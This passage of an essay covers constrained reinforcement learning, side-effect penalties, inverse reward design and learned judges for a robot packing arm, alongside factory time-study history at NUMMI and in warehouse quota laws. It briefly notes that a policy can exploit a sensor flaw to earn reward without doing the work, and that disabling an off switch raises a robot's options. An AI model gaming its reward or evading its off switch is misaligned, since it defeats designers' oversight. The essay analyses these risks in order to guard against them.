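The designers only had to decide that one crushed box an hour was acceptable, without knowing the figure of 2.5. They can still set the wrong limit, as Amazon arguably did when it looked for the fastest picking rate that would keep injuries at their existing level. But they can use the final λ to check the limit. If the boxes contain expensive goods and λ shows that saving one more box would reduce output by only 2.5 cartons, the limit is too loose.

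Designers can also decide how much output they are willing to lose, then reduce harm as far as that allows. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method of this kind, by Saisubramanian and colleagues, for reducing side effects. With an allowed loss of 5 per cent, the arm would divide its time equally between the two policies, seal 95 cartons an hour and still crush 2.

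### Why a limit on the average permits rare disasters

Researchers often test these methods on simulated walking robots with a speed limit. Li and colleagues used a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earn reward for speed and for staying upright, minus a penalty for effort. In each 1,000-step episode, the robot may exceed the speed limit on at most 5 steps according to the main text, although an appendix gives 25. Robots trained with Li and colleagues' method earned high rewards in tests and almost never exceeded the speed limit. Humanoids trained with the comparison methods also complied, but only because they never walked fast enough to reach the limit.

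Speed is an easy harm to constrain because the robot can measure it at every step and can always comply by slowing down. But every step over the limit counts equally, whether the robot is barely over it or moving at twice the limit.

A limit on average cost also doesn't control how the cost is spread over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that causes no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The multiplier responds only to the average, so it doesn't distinguish this policy from one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

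Tetteh and Fleming therefore measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. They tested five standard methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In the nine results they report, the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also failed the ordinary test, because their average cost over all episodes exceeded the limit. The exception had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the best methods' reward on the same task.

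Stricter constraints didn't help in these navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including some that directly targeted the worst episodes, and the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. But in the speed-limited walking tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned high rewards. They suggest that this is because safe, high-reward episodes are common in walking and rare among dense hazards, though they stress that they have only shown an association.

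A limit on the worst tenth still works only if the harm appears in the data. If the packing arm hits the co-worker's hand once in 10,000 cartons, a test of 100 cartons has only a 1 per cent chance of including a hit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that estimates of the worst outcomes become unreliable when violations are rare. One response is to count near misses, which are more common. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with two distance thresholds, so the policy gets a warning signal before it collides.

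### Limits on real robots

Some constrained training has been tested on physical robots. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. SafeVLA trains these models by solving the constrained problem above. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that SafeVLA lowered safety costs without reducing task success, and that this carried over to some real-world tests of picking things up. The survey also warns that such training doesn't guarantee safety on any particular run.

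*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on average cost often allow violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method estimates where the robot can stay safe, pursues the reward only there, and trains the robot to recover when it gets close to danger. Safety cost was 57 per cent lower on average than with SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026), which includes a real-world experiment, describes a model that predicts video of what would happen next and estimates collision risk, so that the policy can learn from imagined collisions. Designers still have to name the harms, since each constraint in the formulation in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) has its own cost signal and limit.

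None of these methods imposes a hard limit, which requires software outside the policy to block or stop the movement. *VLSA* (2025) proposes adding such limits while the robot runs, without retraining the policy. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used hard limits on real two-armed robots that practised without human supervision on tasks such as inserting pins. If a robot left its permitted range, the attempt ended as a failure and the robot reset the scene. Designers have to base a hard limit on something the robot can measure in real time. They can cap the packing arm's grip force, for example, but they can't forbid crushed boxes unless they know how much force each box can take.

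### Penalising change in general

The remedies so far all need a list of harms, but artint.info's *Social Impact* points out that there are too many possible harms to specify for each task. *RoboPRO* (2026) reports that policies touched furniture or other objects even in uncluttered scenes, with collision rates of 9 to 15 per cent. Their success rates didn't reflect these collisions.

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to avoid the list by penalising any large change to the robot's surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × deviation from the reward at each step. The deviation compares the current state of the world with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing in its last step:

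deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the robot could get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't.

A carton might be open, sealed or crushed. From "open" the arm can reach all three states. If it can't unseal a carton, sealing one puts "open" out of reach, so the deviation is one-third. Crushing the sealed carton then puts "sealed" out of reach, which adds another third. The measure therefore penalizes crushing even though nobody specified it, but it also penalizes the sealing that the arm is supposed to do. It makes the arm careful only if β is between about 2.1 and 3. Below that range the hasty policy still scores higher, and above it the arm does best by sealing nothing.

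The effect of a penalty for side effects also depends on the baseline against which the world is compared. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, a program took sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt so that nobody could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When they used the state in which the program had never acted, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, but "doing nothing" has to be defined sensibly. If it means switching off, and a gripper without power lets go, then the baseline includes a dropped box and the penalty doesn't count dropping it as a side effect.

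Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by the robot's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine loses the ability to make many products, so the penalty is large even if none of its goals is about the machine. Five randomly chosen goals were enough. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot can achieve more after disabling its off switch.

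Both papers used only small grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form of their measure is too demanding to compute in anything more complex. No one seems to have published a test of either measure on a physical robot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to the second measure and adjusts its weight during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This replaces a fixed penalty weight with a threshold, much as the Lagrangian does, but someone has to recognise bad outcomes to count them.

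### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if following it in the training environment produces behaviour that is good by the true reward. The written reward therefore gives equal support to two possible true rewards that differ only about things absent from training.

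In the paper "Inverse Reward Design", a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot finds that the reward provides no evidence about lava, so it goes around.

The packing arm might similarly meet a soft box after training only on rigid ones. Suppose that a firm grip saves time worth 0.1 cartons, and that squeezing a soft box either does no harm or does damage worth 10 cartons. The training evidence can't show which is true. If the arm chooses the action with the best worst case, it grips gently.

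Inverse reward design protects against situations that the designer didn't foresee, but it assumes that the written reward was right for the training environment, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If the arm was already crushing boxes in training and the reward ignored this, the method would treat the hasty policy as what the designer wanted.

The original tests again used grid worlds, and there seems to be no published test on a physical robot. *GIFT* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that learn a reward from people. It bases the reward on the person's high-level intent, so that the reward still makes sense when the robot encounters unfamiliar objects.

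### Judges that watch the robot

A learned reward model lets people define good work by example instead of by formula. It watches video of an attempt, reads the instruction and gives the robot a score for each moment. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models:

- ReWind learns from successful robot videos. Its target score at each moment is the fraction of the video that has passed, and altered videos that stand in for failures get a target of zero.
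- GVL asks a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to reason about the video and then score it.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model that its developers trained further to predict progress.

The test used videos of real robots from RoboArena, a project in which people run policies at several sites and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues paired attempts at the same task that people had scored differently. They then measured the fraction of pairs that each model ranked in the same order as people had, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

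The videos covered seven types of task: picking and placing, pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting, pouring, and using tools. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of the pairs for picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting and pouring, and to between 52 and 62 per cent for tool use. A model used in training to choose the better of two attempts at using a tool would therefore choose the worse one 38 to 48 per cent of the time.

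The models tended to give scores that were too high. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring them, but the scores from GVL and ReWind still rose. For ReWind, this is partly because it is trained to give higher scores as a task moves towards completion. A hasty robot also moves steadily towards completion, so these models are likely to miss the carelessness that comes with speed.

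Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, since robotics datasets mostly contain successful attempts. They added examples of failure to GVL's instructions without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures barely helped, but descriptions paired with video improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, they also had to show the model how the score should change from moment to moment, which improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. Nobody had recorded such scores, so they used GVL to generate several sets and kept those that matched the human preference.

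The improvement is worthwhile but leaves many errors. Even if GVL started at 0.62 on tool use and gained ten percentage points, it would still get 28 per cent of the pairs wrong. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on a new task.

One objection is that more video won't solve the problem because a camera can't detect force. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these attempts accurately without feeling any forces. That is a good answer for the lid and the nuts, which people could see, but it doesn't cover harm that is hidden from people too, such as a cracked mug inside a sealed carton.

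Judges built for a single task can use other sensors. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, AI coding agents wrote a separate success check for each task, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The check for inserting a pin combined the pin's visual alignment, the gripper's height and an estimate of force. The check for threading a cable tie used two cameras to avoid false positives. The robots reached a 99 per cent success rate on several tasks, but an attempt could include up to eight tries, so a robot that failed seven times before inserting the pin would still count as successful.

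*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a learned judge's negative score to help update λ, the weight on the constraint penalty, but the simulator's own cost still defines the limit. If designers relied on the judge alone, any harm it missed would count as zero cost, and λ would fall as if the harm had not happened.

### Which remedy catches which harm

| Remedy | What designers must know | Crushed box | Worn gear | Hurried co-worker |
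|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | How to measure the harm, and its price | Yes, if a sensor detects it | Yes, from torque | Only if they measure and price the pace |
| Limit on average cost | How to measure the harm, and a threshold | Yes, on average | Yes, from torque | Partly, since it allows bursts |
| Hard limit | A safe range for something the robot measures | Yes, through grip force | Partly, since it caps only the peaks | Yes, through a minimum time between cartons |
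| General side-effect measure | A weight, and what "doing nothing" means | Yes, for some weights | Hardly | No |
| Inverse reward design | Where the written reward was right | Only for unfamiliar boxes | No, unless the robot senses wear | Doubtful |
| Learned judge | Examples of good and bad work | Only if the damage is visible | No | Only with a view of the person and suitable examples |

A limit on average wear suits gearboxes, because the owner cares about the total over many cartons and can accept occasional hard movements. A gearbox's life falls roughly with the cube of the torque, so the measure of wear should be torque cubed, added up over the cycle. A cap on peak torque alone would let the arm wear out its gearbox with many moderately fast movements.

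General measures handle gear wear badly because of the discount factor. Turner and colleagues used 0.996, which at 50 steps a second gives a half-life of about 3.5 seconds, so a gearbox failure next year effectively doesn't count. Designers could include the gear's condition in the state, but only if they had already thought of the harm.

The co-worker is the hardest case. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that attainable utility preservation protects the robot's own options. This method may discourage the arm from knocking the person over, because that changes what the arm can do next, but the arm loses no options when the person stacks faster. Inverse reward design might make the arm cautious around people if training included none, but the arm would need some way to represent how its pace affects them. A learned judge with a camera on the co-worker might detect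 rushing but not the start of tendon pain.

A limit on pace works better, provided it applies to every carton rather than to the day's average. If the limit were an average of 90 cartons an hour, the arm could run at 100 all morning and slow down in the afternoon, when the co-worker's shoulders are already tired. A minimum of 40 seconds between cartons would prevent that. But 40 seconds may still be too short, and we can't tell from the arm's data, because the safe pace depends on how heavy the cartons are, how high the co-worker has to stack them and what else the job involves.

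## How did factories find the costs the stopwatch missed, and does this carry over to robots?

Employers who timed work couldn't tell from their output records whether a pace was safe. They mostly learned about problems from the workers, who went on strike, called in inspectors, got hurt or quietly ignored the target. Robots do none of this, so a company that runs them has to get the information in other ways.

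### From a strike to a law

In August 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory near Boston, walked out rather than work under a stopwatch. Westlander recounts in *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* that Taylor considered the army's way of making munitions old-fashioned and wanted the army to adopt his system. The moulders went back after about a week, but the strike led to the congressional hearings at which Taylor said that no task should overwork a man.

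From 1915, the U.S. Congress included a clause in military spending acts that withheld pay from anyone in charge of government employees for the time they spent timing those employees' work with a stopwatch. The clause also banned bonuses on top of regular wages, including bonuses for speed, except for suggestions that improved a plant or saved money. The restriction lasted until 1949.

The strike was an early warning, since the moulders objected before anyone had injury figures for the new system. But a manager can't tell from a strike alone whether the pace is dangerous, the pay is unfair or the workers find being watched humiliating. The law had a similar weakness, because it took away the stopwatch without setting a safe pace.

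In 1915 the Commission on Industrial Relations had Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, study shops that used scientific management. Hoxie visited them with a management expert and a trade unionist. They found that practice varied widely and often departed from Taylor's principles, and that standard times depended on judgements such as whom to time and how much to allow for fatigue. Later writers have questioned the inquiry's impartiality, but Locke (1980), who rejects most criticisms of Taylor, concedes in *The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor* that fatigue allowances are still partly subjective. Locke also says that workers are most likely to resist time study when they distrust management, often because it has cut their rates before.

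### Workers who timed themselves

Letting workers do the timing might address both the distrust and the errors. The best-known example is New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota that opened in 1984 in a closed GM plant in Fremont, California. Most of its workers came from the old plant, where 20 to 25 per cent of workers were typically absent. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, interviewed managers, union officials and workers at NUMMI, including supporters of a dissident union group.

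The old plant had 82 industrial engineers, and NUMMI had none. Workers timed one another with stopwatches, took the best performance, split it into small parts and tried to improve each part. They weren't allowed to run between stations, because the aim was a pace they could sustain. They then agreed on a method with the team on the other shift, and everyone had to follow it to the second until someone proposed a better one. A manager called this "the intelligent interpretation and application of Taylor's time and motion studies".

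One team leader at NUMMI told Adler that engineers tended to overlook details such as the height of the parts or the position of a hose. Workers were supposed to rotate through their team's jobs so that nobody would be stuck all day with the worst one. NUMMI could adapt to a new line speed in four to six weeks, while a traditional plant might need six months to a year.

The results were impressive:

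| | Old GM plant, 1978 | NUMMI, 1986 | Toyota's sister plant in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, adjusted | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

These figures come from John Krafcik, whose comparison of four plants at MIT later grew into an international study (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). Krafcik had been a quality engineer at NUMMI, so he knew the plant well but may have been sympathetic to it. The adjusted figures allow for differences in car size, welds, options, automation and relief time. Adler prints 48.5 hours as the old plant's adjusted total, but its two parts, 24.2 hours of hourly work and 4.9 of salaried work, add up to 29.1.

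Before adjustment, NUMMI seems to have more than doubled productivity. After adjustment, it produced about 48 per cent more per hour of work than the old plant. Much of that gain probably came from a faster pace. The old plant's standards kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, and NUMMI's for about 57. That difference alone would raise output by 27 per cent, leaving another 17 per cent to come from better methods and everything else (1.27 × 1.17 = 1.48). This calculation is rough, because not everyone worked on the line or exactly to the norm, but it suggests that pace contributed at least as much as method, unlike in Gilbreth's bricklaying.

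The balance varied within the plant. The manager of the stamping shop, which presses steel into body parts, told Adler that the output of its best line rose from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years. He credited over 90 per cent of the gain to training and workers' suggestions.

Nobody Adler interviewed wanted to go back to the old plant. By 1991, more than 90 per cent of employees said they were satisfied, and absenteeism was only about 3 per cent. One team leader said he worked harder but went home less tired, because he kept a steady pace instead of rushing to earn a few minutes' break. Workers may also have been afraid of losing their jobs, since those from the old plant who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40 per cent.

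Some workers thought the standards were too tight. One said that younger people on the night shift set a pace that older workers couldn't match. Another said that the standards often left out tasks such as fetching parts from a storage bin or replacing a broken tool. An allowance for unavoidable delay is supposed to cover these tasks, so workers who time themselves can omit them just as an engineer can. A third worker refused to report spare seconds because he expected management to fill them with more work.

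### The stop cord

NUMMI also gave workers a cord to pull when they saw a problem. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that Toyota's managers had argued about whether to install it, because they wondered if workers would pull it just to rest. A pull called the team leader. If they fixed the problem before the next car reached the team's area, a second pull kept the line moving. Otherwise the line stopped.

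A senior manager estimated that workers on NUMMI's final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. At one car a minute, that is a loss of about 30 cars per shift, which NUMMI accepted to catch faults early.

The plant measured its progress on quality partly by the drop in cord pulls, but pulls also drop if workers become afraid to use the cord. One team leader said supervisors rushed over to restart the line, sometimes without staying to ask what was wrong. Adler's later interviews suggest this was temporary.

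Parker and Slaughter (1989), in *Management's "Ideal" Concept*, argue that the pressure was built into the system, which they call "management by stress". If every station runs smoothly, managers conclude that the line has too many people or parts. They speed it up or take workers away until some stations have trouble keeping up, fix those stations and then repeat. Parker and Slaughter cite a textbook example in which five members of a team are busy every second and the sixth has 45 idle seconds a minute. Sharing the idle time equally would give each person 7.5 seconds. The textbook advises against this because people would slow down to fill the time, and recommends looking for ways to eliminate the sixth person's remaining work.

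A worker who falls behind on such a line has no good choice. Pulling the cord brings a supervisor. Asking the team leader for help leaves the rest of the team without cover, and following the car past the end of the station gets in the next worker's way. At Mazda's plant in Michigan, a woman pulled the cord several times one day, and the next day managers set up a camera to film her. She tried to catch up by following the cars further along the line, fell off the end of a platform and injured her ankle. The managers blamed her for not pulling the cord.

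Parker and Slaughter also report that some NUMMI workers came in early or used their breaks to prepare parts. If so, the plant's hours per car may have left out some of the work.

They were campaigning against the system, and the Mazda story comes from one co-worker. But Adler and colleagues confirm that the union at NUMMI had given up its right to strike over work standards and safety. Workers who were afraid to pull the cord therefore had less recourse than workers in an ordinary GM plant.

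### Good cars and average injury rates

NUMMI's injury record was much less impressive than its productivity. For most of the period from 1988 to 1992, it recorded between 30 and 45 work-related injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 workers. In 1992, American car plants of its size averaged 35.2, and the best quarter of them averaged 24.2. NUMMI probably reported more of its injuries than most plants did, but its rate did not fall over those years, while quality and efficiency kept improving.

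A critic in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* objected that Adler and a co-author had praised NUMMI's ability to learn without presenting data on how much it learned. The injury record supports this objection, since a plant can learn quickly about what it measures and rewards but learn little about other things. A member of NUMMI's safety staff said that managers concentrated on quality and productivity because their superiors pressed them on both. The plant had nine safety staff for 3,700 workers, and none had more than a few weeks of formal training in ergonomics.

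The problem became obvious when NUMMI began building its 1993 models in August 1992. Many parts didn't fit, so workers pushed and wrenched them into place. Parts that should have taken 10 seconds to install took 20 or 30. NUMMI had also suspended job rotation until people had learned their main jobs, so workers strained the same muscles all day. As absences rose, team leaders had to fill in and couldn't train anyone for a second job, which delayed rotation further.

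In the month after production restarted, 12 per cent more workers missed work because of job-related injuries and illnesses than a year earlier. In October the union called in California's workplace safety agency, which issued two citations for serious violations in January 1993. NUMMI's managers had been trying to fix the badly fitting parts, which would eventually help both safety and output. They had put less effort into measures such as rotation, which would have protected workers immediately but slowed production.

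NUMMI changed its approach for a new truck in 1995. The workers who planned the line received extensive ergonomics training, and everyone rotated between at least two jobs from the first truck onwards. Over the first three months, the truck area reported nearly 30 per cent fewer injuries than in the previous year. The line reached full output in 48 days, compared with a planned 77, whereas the 1993 cars had taken 77 days, compared with a planned 60. The case shows that a plant can sometimes reduce injuries without losing speed, but not how much rotation or training contributed, because better-fitting parts probably explain much of both improvements.

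Even then, the official count was incomplete. Some managers and coworkers suspected injured workers of faking, so people delayed reporting pain to avoid looking like shirkers. The delay increased the risk of a worse injury.

### Quota laws

Workers at NUMMI at least knew the standard they had to meet, while workers in some warehouses have had to guess. In 2021, California passed a law that requires certain warehouses to tell employees their quotas and what discipline they face for missing them. Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* describes it as the first such law in the United States and Rhode Island as the latest state to pass one. New York, Minnesota and Washington are among the states that passed similar laws in between.

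California's law also bars quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. A worker who thinks a quota does this can ask for a written description of the quota and 90 days of their own speed records. These rules work like constraints, but they don't cap the pace of work, unlike the repetition limit that Amazon's ergonomists had proposed.

There seems to be no published study that isolates the effect of these laws on injuries. In one enforcement case, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for not giving workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas. The dispute shows a weakness of notice laws, since an employer can pressure workers by comparing them with their colleagues, without setting a fixed quota.

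### Why the output record misled employers

Workers also protected themselves by limiting their output. In the mid-1940s, the sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a machine shop that paid by the piece, and published a study of it in 1952. The shop guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On jobs with a generous price, which the workers called "gravy", they stopped at about $1.25 an hour because, like Taylor's machinists, they expected a price cut if they earned more. On jobs with a low price, called "stinkers", they saw little chance of beating the guarantee, so they worked slowly and took the 85 cents.

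Suppose a job pays 5 cents a piece and an operator can make 40 pieces an hour. If the limit on earnings is $1.25 an hour, the operator can earn up to $10 in an eight-hour shift, which takes 200 pieces. The operator finishes them in five hours and spends the other three looking busy. The employer records an average of 25 pieces an hour. The employer loses output, but the operator keeps some slack, and nobody discovers how much a full shift at 40 an hour would hurt.

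If nearly everyone earns only the guaranteed pay on one job but does well on others, that job's standard is probably too tight. Employers could have used this as a warning, although they couldn't be sure whether the job was too hard or the workers were bargaining for a better price.

### What a robot doesn't do

A robot doesn't hold back output to avoid a higher target later. If an engineer raises the packing arm's target from 90 cartons an hour to 100 and then to 110, the arm will speed up to meet each one if it can, and the engineer will meet no resistance when the pace becomes harmful. Taylor could tell that his ball inspectors were tiring because they produced more when he shortened their day. The arm's output may not reveal wear, because the arm may pack at full speed until the week its gearbox fails.

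A robot's timing records are more reliable than a worker's in one way, since the arm doesn't slow down when someone times it. But a policy can still exploit a flaw in the reward and deliver less than its designers wanted. It does this without any intention to cheat, whereas Roy's operators knew what their employer wanted and deliberately gave less of it.

A policy is also much more likely than a worker to find such a flaw. Suppose an unusual wrist movement can trigger the sensor that counts sealed cartons, and a packer makes that movement by accident once in 10,000 cartons. At 632 cartons a shift, a worker would make it about once every 16 shifts and might not notice. A training run with 1,000 simulated arms, each packing 100 cartons an hour, would produce it about ten times per simulated hour. If the movement earns a point without sealing a carton, training will make it more common. A worker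 who noticed the flaw might also choose not to exploit it, out of honesty or fear of getting caught.

People who work near robots still tire, complain and refuse. They may be the only source of warnings that the pace is too fast for them, so it is important not to treat them merely as a cause of stoppages.

### What a robot programme needs instead

Robots are also easier to study than workers in some ways. An engineer can record the torque in every joint of a robot arm, but nobody could measure the strain on a picker's tendons. The same arm can pack identical cartons at two speeds, so differences between sturdy and frail workers don't distort the comparison the way they distorted Amazon's.

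| In the factory | What it could reveal | What a robot programme needs |
|---|---|---|
| Injury records | Damage that builds up slowly | A wear log for each joint, with the speed at which the robot was running |
| Complaints | Harm that doesn't reduce output | Counts of drops, hard contacts and near misses, plus reports from people nearby |
| The stop cord | Trouble that someone can still fix | A stop that anyone nearby can use without penalty |
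| Workers timing their own jobs | Awkward movements and small delays | Trials at varied speed, planned with the people who load, clear and repair the robot |
| Refusals and strikes | A target that has gone too far | A speed limit that the production manager can't raise alone |
| Quota notices | The target itself | A visible record of the target speed and every change to it |

A wear log is useful only if someone compares it with output. NUMMI had injury figures for years before it acted on them. For the packing arm, the log could show estimated gearbox wear, based on the cube of torque, next to cartons per hour. An engineer would then see on the first day how much a faster cycle adds to the estimated wear. The log should also include repairs, because the formula could be wrong for that gearbox.

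A stop button needs safeguards against the problems that NUMMI's critics described. If a company sets a target for fewer stops, supervisors can meet it by discouraging people from pressing the button. It is safer to record the reason for each stop and occasionally watch the work to check whether people are letting problems pass. Stops also shouldn't count against the person who pressed the button or against their team's output. As the forklift death showed, the robot should restart only when a person resets it.

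Robots have their greatest advantage in speed trials, but rare harms are still hard to measure. Suppose the arm cracks one mug in 100 at normal speed and an engineer wants to know whether a faster speed doubles that. The engineer needs about 2,300 mugs at each speed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At 400 mugs an hour, that takes about 12 hours in total. The engineer should switch between the speeds at random during the day, so that a bad batch of mugs doesn't affect the results for only one speed.

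If the harm is a blow to the co-worker's hand that happens once in 10,000 cartons, the same test needs about 235,000 cartons at each speed. That would take roughly seven months of continuous running, during which people would be hit around 70 times. Engineers should instead test with a dummy hand and count near misses, such as the gripper passing within a few centimetres of it. If near misses are 100 times as common as blows and increase with speed in the same proportion, about 2,300 cartons at each speed are enough. But people get tired and reach in to catch falling cartons, which a dummy hand doesn't do, so engineers also have to keep counting near misses once people are working beside the arm.
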